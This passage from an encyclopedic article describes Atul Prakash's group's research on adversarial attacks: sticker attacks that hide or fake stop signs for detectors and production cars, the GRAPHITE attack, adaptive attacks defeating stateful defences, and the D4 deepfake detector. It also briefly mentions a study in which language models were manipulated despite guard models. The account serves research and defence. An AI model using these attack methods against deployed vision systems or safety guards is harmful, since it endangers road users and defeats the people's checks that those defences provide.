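3. A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels replaces the old measure of size. This gives smooth blobs of color instead of fine speckle, and the blobs work from farther away.

The researchers filmed each altered sign from 30 feet away until it left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector failed to find it. They had designed the patterns only for YOLO, and ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos to see whether the attack would work on it too.

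| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

This answered the narrow question, since physical patterns that fool a detector evidently exist. The result was weaker than the original in some respects. The attack was designed to make the sign disappear, not to turn it into a speed limit sign, though Evtimov's poster *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors* shows one case in which YOLO detected an umbrella instead. There are no matching figures for a clean sign, so some of the missed frames may be ordinary mistakes. This matters most for Faster R-CNN, which output only detections with a confidence score of at least 80%. Thirty feet is also close, since a car at ordinary city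 speeds would have to detect the sign from farther away.

The researchers acknowledged that poor light, long distance or a sharp angle could blur the pattern until it stopped working. They had also tested the detector on its own and left moving vehicles and complete driving systems to later work.

They also reported early results for the opposite attack. When they put several printed stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO detected stop signs that weren't there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

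### Tests on production cars

For several years there was little evidence about how such attacks affected cars people actually buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent models from best-selling American-market brands for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a University of California, Irvine study they presented in 2025. These cars recognize signs with a camera and show them to the driver. The researchers tried three published attacks, including the detector version of RP2. Its code was not public, so they rebuilt it, and their version succeeded 60.5% of the time on YOLO, close to the original's 63.5%.

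The researchers had no access to the cars' models, so they designed the stickers using two public detectors and hoped the stickers would also fool the cars. They tested 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and type of sign, three times each, at 5 miles per hour in a rooftop parking lot. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, one of which used RP2, the attack succeeded every time. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, which still recognized speed limit signs.

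Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for the many failures. Three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had detected it. The researchers showed a car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The car still acted as if the sign were there.

Suppose a car gets ten independent looks at a stop sign and the stickers defeat each look with a probability of 0.85. To hide the sign they have to defeat all ten, which happens with probability

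0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

A fake sign needs to fool the car only once. Even with a chance of just 0.15 per look, it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

In practice, successive looks at a sign are not independent, so the actual gap may be smaller, but this is why per-frame success rates can be so misleading. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to include this memory, the success rates of some attacks, originally reported as 50% to 90%, dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

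UC Irvine (2025) called the study the first demonstration that stickers on signs can confuse self-driving vehicles. That wording is too strong for a test of dashboard displays in which 28 of 30 combinations failed. In the same announcement, Wang said that faking a stop sign was "much easier than we expected".

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a newer test with a similar result. Two production cars from leading brands accepted fake signs in 97% of trials overall, displaying a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning after driving past. The trials took place on one sunny afternoon, with ten runs for each scenario, and the attack does not use RP2. Still, the evidence so far suggests that faking a sign is a more practical threat to current cars than hiding one, the aim of most earlier work on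 detectors.

### The museum sign and DARPA

The sign at the Science Museum was part of "Driverless: Who is in Control?", a free exhibition due to run through October 2020, according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *In London?* (2019). It was probably not the sign from the famous experiment, in which black and white stickers caused a stop sign to be misread as a speed limit sign. Barncard (2020) described the exhibit as having two narrow bands of colored blobs, which matches the stickers for YOLO, in a University of Wisconsin news story, *Teaching machine learning to check senses may avoid sophisticated attacks*.

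Prakash's profile at MICDE also credits the work with inspiring GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a four-year program on machine learning defenses at DARPA, the U.S. Department of Defense's research agency. DARPA's documents partly support this. The program's announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (DARPA, 2019), opens with a stop sign that a model misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. It calls this "a commonly cited example" and does not name the researchers. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (DARPA, 2019), gives stickers on a street sign as an example of physical attacks, which it describes as "of prime importance to real systems".

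The experiment clearly helped DARPA explain why the program was needed, but it is harder to say whether it inspired the program. The call for proposals puts more emphasis on the general problem that new attacks kept breaking defenses and nobody had a good theory of why. But Temple-Raston reported for NPR in *Computer Scientists Work To Fix Easily Fooled AI* that the experiment had caught DARPA's attention.

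In the test, a person drove the car, a phone recorded the video, and the researchers ran their own classifier on the cropped frames. DARPA's announcement and the NPR story both wrongly described the altered sign as fooling a self-driving car's system.

GARD later produced public tools for testing defenses. According to DARPA's *GARD*, one of them is a dataset for studying physical attacks on object detectors. Prakash became a co-investigator on a $2.7 million DARPA grant led by Somesh Jha at Wisconsin.

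### Who led the work

Accounts differ on whose project it was. According to MICDE's profile, it originated in Prakash's group, and Barncard called the exhibit "one of Prakash's stop signs". The UW Security and Privacy Lab's *In London?* (2019) calls it "the UW Stop Sign". TechRadar's *Driverless cars can be tricked with simple stickers on road signs* mentioned only University of Washington researchers in its opening account, while Temple-Raston described a team led by Dawn Song. The Science Museum Group's catalog entry, *US Stop Sign with adversarial examples*, credits Washington, Michigan, Berkeley and Stony Brook. Another of its entries, *Adversarial Stickers*, credits eight printed stickers to Fernandes and colleagues at Washington.

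The order of the authors does not settle the matter. Evtimov, who was at Washington, came first in the July 2017 version, but that list, as Schneier (2017) reproduced it in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, was alphabetical. Eykholt, who was at Michigan, came first in the final version, where a footnote states that he and Evtimov contributed equally.

Michigan has the most connections to the study. Five of the study's nine final authors worked at Michigan or had recently earned their doctorates there, and a Michigan server hosted the project's website. These connections make Michigan's account plausible, but they don't show who had the idea, and the equal first authorship suggests that at least two groups did much of the work.

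## Defences, later machine learning research, and public statements on AI

The DARPA project led by Somesh Jha, listed on Prakash's CV as "Enhancing ML Robustness Using Physical-world Constraints", ran from December 2019 to November 2023. Prakash was a co-investigator, along with Kassem Fawaz of Wisconsin and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto. One of the team's ideas was that a machine should check its sensors against one another and against what is physically plausible.

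Jha explained this to Barncard using the altered stop sign. The stickers may make the camera misread it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, but they don't affect the LIDAR or GPS readings. LIDAR, which maps shapes with laser light, detects an octagon, and speed limit signs aren't octagonal. GPS places the car at the intersection of two major roads, where a stop sign is more likely.

Such a system still needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree, and an overly cautious rule can ruin its accuracy. Jha's example was an algorithm that labels every object a cat, which is hard to attack but useless. Prakash had begun related work a few months earlier, using a $220,000 grant from Ford to study how self-driving cars should make decisions when an attacker has manipulated their sensor data.

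Much of what Prakash later published with Jha dealt only with images. This includes GRAPHITE, a tool for generating physical attacks, and a study of defenses that track past queries. DARPA helped fund both.

### GRAPHITE: testing defenses with automatic attacks

The original stop-sign attack required full access to the model and some manual experimentation to decide where to place the stickers. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) removed both requirements. Ryan Feng and Neal Mangaokar were doctoral students under Prakash. The team presented the final version at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022.

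GRAPHITE needs only the label a model outputs, not its confidence scores. This makes the search harder, because most small changes to an image leave the label unchanged, so the attacker can't tell whether they helped. GRAPHITE therefore tests each candidate under 100 simulated combinations of viewing angle, lighting and blur, and measures the share in which the model outputs the label the attacker wants. Feng and colleagues call this share transform-robustness, and a rise from 60% to 63%, for example, shows that a change helped a little.

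The search looks for a mask M and a perturbation δ that make this total as small as possible:

λ‖M‖₀ − E[F(t(x + M · δ)) = y′]

As in RP2, λ weights the size of the change, measured here by ‖M‖₀, the number of altered pixels. The second term is the transform-robustness, or how often the model F labels the altered image y′ across the simulated conditions t. Finding the best mask is NP-complete, so no known fast method works in every case, and GRAPHITE approximates it instead. It starts with the target sign covering the entire real sign, removes pieces that contribute little, and then adjusts the colors of what remains.

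The researchers attacked a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign, trying to make it mistake each kind for every other, a total of 1,806 pairs. On average, the attack changed 16.6% of the image, took 126,000 queries and produced the chosen label in 77.8% of simulated views. It often did poorly on triangular signs, because the target sign did not fit inside them. It failed to make a yield sign register as a stop sign in any simulated view.

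They also printed stickers for a real stop sign and photographed it from 14 positions in three kinds of light. The classifier labelled it a 30 km/h speed limit sign in 201 of 210 photographs. With a different set of stickers, it labelled the stop sign a pedestrian sign in 198 of 210. This time an object detector cropped the photographs, which addresses part of the criticism of the first stop-sign study. But the detector had to find the stop sign before the classifier could mislabel it, so the result applies only to systems in which the classifier determines the final label.

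In a 2022 workshop talk, *Robust physical perturbation attacks and defenses for deep learning visual classifiers*, Prakash presented GRAPHITE as an aid to developing and evaluating defenses. He highlighted a faster setting that found attacks for 92.2% of the pairs with an average of 566 queries. Those attacks are much weaker, with an average transform-robustness of 19.9%, because an attack counted if it worked in at least one simulated view.

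The team tested GRAPHITE against PatchGuard, a defense with a mathematical guarantee against attacks confined to one small patch. PatchGuard uses a model in which each internal feature depends on only a small region of the image. A patch can therefore affect only a few features, and it has to push them to suspiciously high values to change the label. GRAPHITE can spread its changes over the image, which the guarantee does not cover. On 50 pairs of small images, its attacks had an average transform-robustness of 72.5% and changed about 16% of the pixels. In one case, changing ten pixels made the model label a dog as a cat.

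### Stateful defenses

A black-box attack usually involves sending the model many similar images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed using this pattern to detect attacks. A stateful defense compares each new query with stored past queries, and rejects the query or bans the account if the match is too close. Defenses against white-box attacks had mostly failed, and the paper argued that stored queries would give the defender a new advantage. The developers of Blacklight, a later system, reported that it reduced the success rate of several common attacks to 0%.

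In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four of these defences against attackers who adapt to how the defence responds. They ran standard and adaptive versions of six known attacks on 100 examples each, with a limit of 100,000 queries per example and the defences active throughout. The table shows the success rates of the best standard and best adaptive attacks against three of the defences.

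| Defense | Task | Best standard attack | Best adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0% | 99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 0% | 100% |
| Blacklight | CelebaHQ (faces) | 0% | 100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 29% | 99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 28% | 100% |
| PIHA | CelebaHQ | 39% | 100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 91% | 100% |

IIoT-SDA was already weak, since one standard attack succeeded against it 91% of the time. Some adaptive attacks did much worse than the best ones, and one succeeded only 38% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet, but a defender has to stop all of them. The fourth defense, the 2019 original, bans accounts, so it is of little use where an attacker can easily open new ones.

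The researchers then looked for a simple repair. Making Blacklight treat more queries as similar raised its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, and every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they replaced its method of comparing images with each of two widely used alternatives, one of the attacks still succeeded 99% and 96% of the time. Against Blacklight and PIHA running together, attacks succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. A defense could also give random answers to suspicious queries, but an attacker might detect this statistically, and an honest user who submitted the same picture twice could get a wrong label.

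False alarms may limit any defense of this kind. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyzed the trade-off between detecting attacks and raising false alarms, and derived upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of comparison methods.

Publishing a way around existing defenses is risky. Feng and colleagues defended doing so by arguing that people had already used black-box attacks on real systems, and that developers needed to learn how weak these defenses were before relying on them.

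### D4: splitting an image among several detectors

Deepfake detectors have a similar problem. Adding a perturbation too faint for people to notice can make a detector label a generated image as real. *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector designed to resist such attacks in the black-box setting. Ashish Hooda was at Wisconsin with Jha and Fawaz. The team presented the final version of the paper in 2024.

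A standard calculation breaks an image down into wave patterns of different frequencies, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. Image generators leave traces throughout this range. The researchers found that a detector could perform well with only about 6% of the frequencies, chosen at random, but not with a small share of the pixels.

D4 uses this redundancy to divide the frequencies among several models and combines their outputs by voting. With two models, it splits the spectrum into f₁ and f₂, giving one model [f₁; 0] and the other [0; f₂], with the missing frequencies set to zero. An attacker can't fool both by altering the same frequency. To keep any one model from being easy to attack, D4 ranks the frequencies by how much an attack exploits them and assigns them to the models in turn.

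Hooda and colleagues also proved a result about how many independent directions an attacker can use, where a direction is a way of changing the image that fools the detector. For a single model, the maximum is about

ε²‖g‖² / γ²

Here ε is the largest change allowed, g measures how sensitive the model's error is to changes in the image, and γ is the increase in error needed to flip the answer. Now suppose n similar models each receive different frequencies, and the detector reports a fake if any one of them does. The attacker has to fool them all, and the maximum drops to

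ε²‖g‖² / (nγ²)

Four models therefore leave about a quarter as many directions as one would. This makes the search harder but doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

The main test used generated bedroom pictures and six black-box attacks, with 100 images and up to 50,000 queries per attack. Average precision measures how well a detector separates real from fake images when nobody is attacking it.

| Detector | Average precision | Success rate of the best attack |
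| --- | --- | --- |
| EnsembleDet | 100% | 100% |
| ARDD | 100% | 100% |
| ARDD, trained on adversarial examples | 100% | 97% |
| One model with all frequencies | 98% | 93% |
| D4 with four models | 93% | 28% |

D4's large gain in robustness came with some loss of precision. It was also robust on pictures from two other generators. The best attack succeeded 15% of the time on one and never on the other.

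D4 was less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of fakes. The bedroom pictures came from diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. On pictures from GANs, an older type of generator, average precision fell to between 59% and 67%, when guessing would give 50% on a balanced test set. The diffusion models in the study dated from 2020 to 2022, and Hooda and colleagues acknowledged that D4 might fail on future generators that don't leave the same traces. They left white-box attacks to later work.

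The study of stateful defenses is another reason for caution. Most of the attacks on D4 were standard ones with default settings. D4's precision stayed at 92% against one method for evading frequency-based detectors, but that method was not designed specifically for D4.

### Test-time canonicalization

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses mistakes that happen without an attacker. Image models learn mostly from photographs of upright objects in good light, so they can fail when an object is sideways or the light is an unusual color. The usual remedies are to train on altered images or to build a symmetry such as rotation into the model. Both require developers to know in advance which changes to expect.

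Their method, FoCal, leaves the model as it is and changes the picture. It generates different versions of the input, picks the most typical one, and passes that to the model. Let x be the image, T the set of possible changes, and E a score called the energy, which is low for typical images. FoCal chooses

t* = arg min E(t(x)), over all t in T

and the model then works on t*(x).

Suppose T contains eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. FoCal generates the same eight pictures from a photograph in any of these orientations and picks the same one, so the model gives the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, for example if the energy favored upside-down pictures and the model therefore always received one.

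The energy therefore has to reflect what ordinary pictures look like. FoCal takes it from two existing models trained on huge numbers of images, and adds the two scores with adjustable weights:

- CLIP measures how well an image matches a written description. FoCal compares the image with a list of categories and computes α · mean − β · max of the match scores. The result is low when the image matches one category much better than the average category.
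- Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. FoCal adds noise ε to the picture, has the model estimate it as ε̂, and averages ‖ε − ε̂‖². The error tends to be smaller for typical images.

FoCal can try all eight rotations because there are so few. Colors vary continuously, so it uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new attempt based on the scores so far and usually finds a good version within 50 to 100 attempts. For a new viewpoint, a generative model uses a single picture to produce views of the object 30 degrees apart. The hidden sides are guesses, so the argument about rotations holds only approximately for viewpoints.

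FoCal improved accuracy most for viewpoint, from 12% to 62% on the hardest views of objects in a 3D collection. It also improved accuracy on frames from real videos by 43.8% in one test and 26.8% in another. The researchers chose those frames because the classifier gave the correct label a low probability, so ordinary images would probably benefit less.

FoCal raised accuracy by an average of 9.9% on images with shifted colors and 4.1% on images with altered contrast, though methods trained specifically to correct color did better. It matched or beat PRLC, a system trained to handle rotation, in every comparison on that task. But it had little advantage over ordinary training on rotated images. In a small experiment, such training gave 72% accuracy on rotated images, FoCal alone gave 72.1%, and the two together gave 73.2%. FoCal seems most useful when retraining is impractical or nobody knows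 beforehand how the images will change.

It is also slow because it has to generate and score every candidate. In an early experiment, a quick check distinguished upright from rotated images with 95% accuracy, so a system might run the full search only when necessary. Someone still has to decide whether to search over rotations, colors or viewpoints, and Singhal and colleagues left automating that choice to future work.

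### Training data, shopping sites and language models

The group also aims to make machine learning cheaper. dblp lists several papers on coreset selection, which means choosing a small part of a dataset to train on in place of the whole. Haizhong Zheng, another of Prakash's doctoral students, was the first author of ELFS, presented at ICLR in 2025. ELFS groups similar unlabeled examples to assign them provisional labels, then uses those labels to decide which examples to select. This could save labeling costs as well as computing time.

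Elisa Tsai, also a doctoral student, led a 2025 study of unfavorable financial terms in the fine print of shopping websites. She worked with co-authors including Mangaokar, Zheng and Prakash to measure such terms at scale and detect them automatically. Prakash's CV lists a $120,000 gift from OpenAI for research on assistants that detect scams.

According to MICDE, a 2024 paper from the group showed that the language models of the time could be manipulated even when other models served as safety guards.

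Zheng completed his doctorate in 2024 and became a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon. Feng, Mangaokar and Tsai finished in 2025. Feng and Tsai went to Google, and Mangaokar joined Meta's AI research lab.

### Teaching and public statements

In 2018 Prakash spoke about the stop-sign attacks at a car security conference in Michigan and gave a keynote on them at a security conference in Bengaluru. He has been an associate editor of the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* since 2020. In 2021 he was one of ten contributors to its discussion of the SolarWinds incident, in which attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's widely used software. In 2022 he and Mangaokar published an article in the magazine on misconceptions about deepfake detection and the ways it fails.

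Prakash created a graduate course on trustworthy machine learning and taught it with Feng, Tsai and Zheng. On his web page, he offers materials from the course and invites others to exchange ideas about teaching similar courses. From 2020 to 2024 he led a $300,000 National Science Foundation project on how students understand cybersecurity and AI and what they find difficult.

His comments on the AI minor that Michigan established in winter 2026 are about access to education. In Michigan Engineering's *New AI minor launches for students across disciplines*, he welcomed a program that lets students in fields such as music, pharmacy and architecture take "the same courses that our majors take in the AI area". He takes no position on catastrophic AI risk or AI regulation in these remarks or in the abstract of his 2022 talk.
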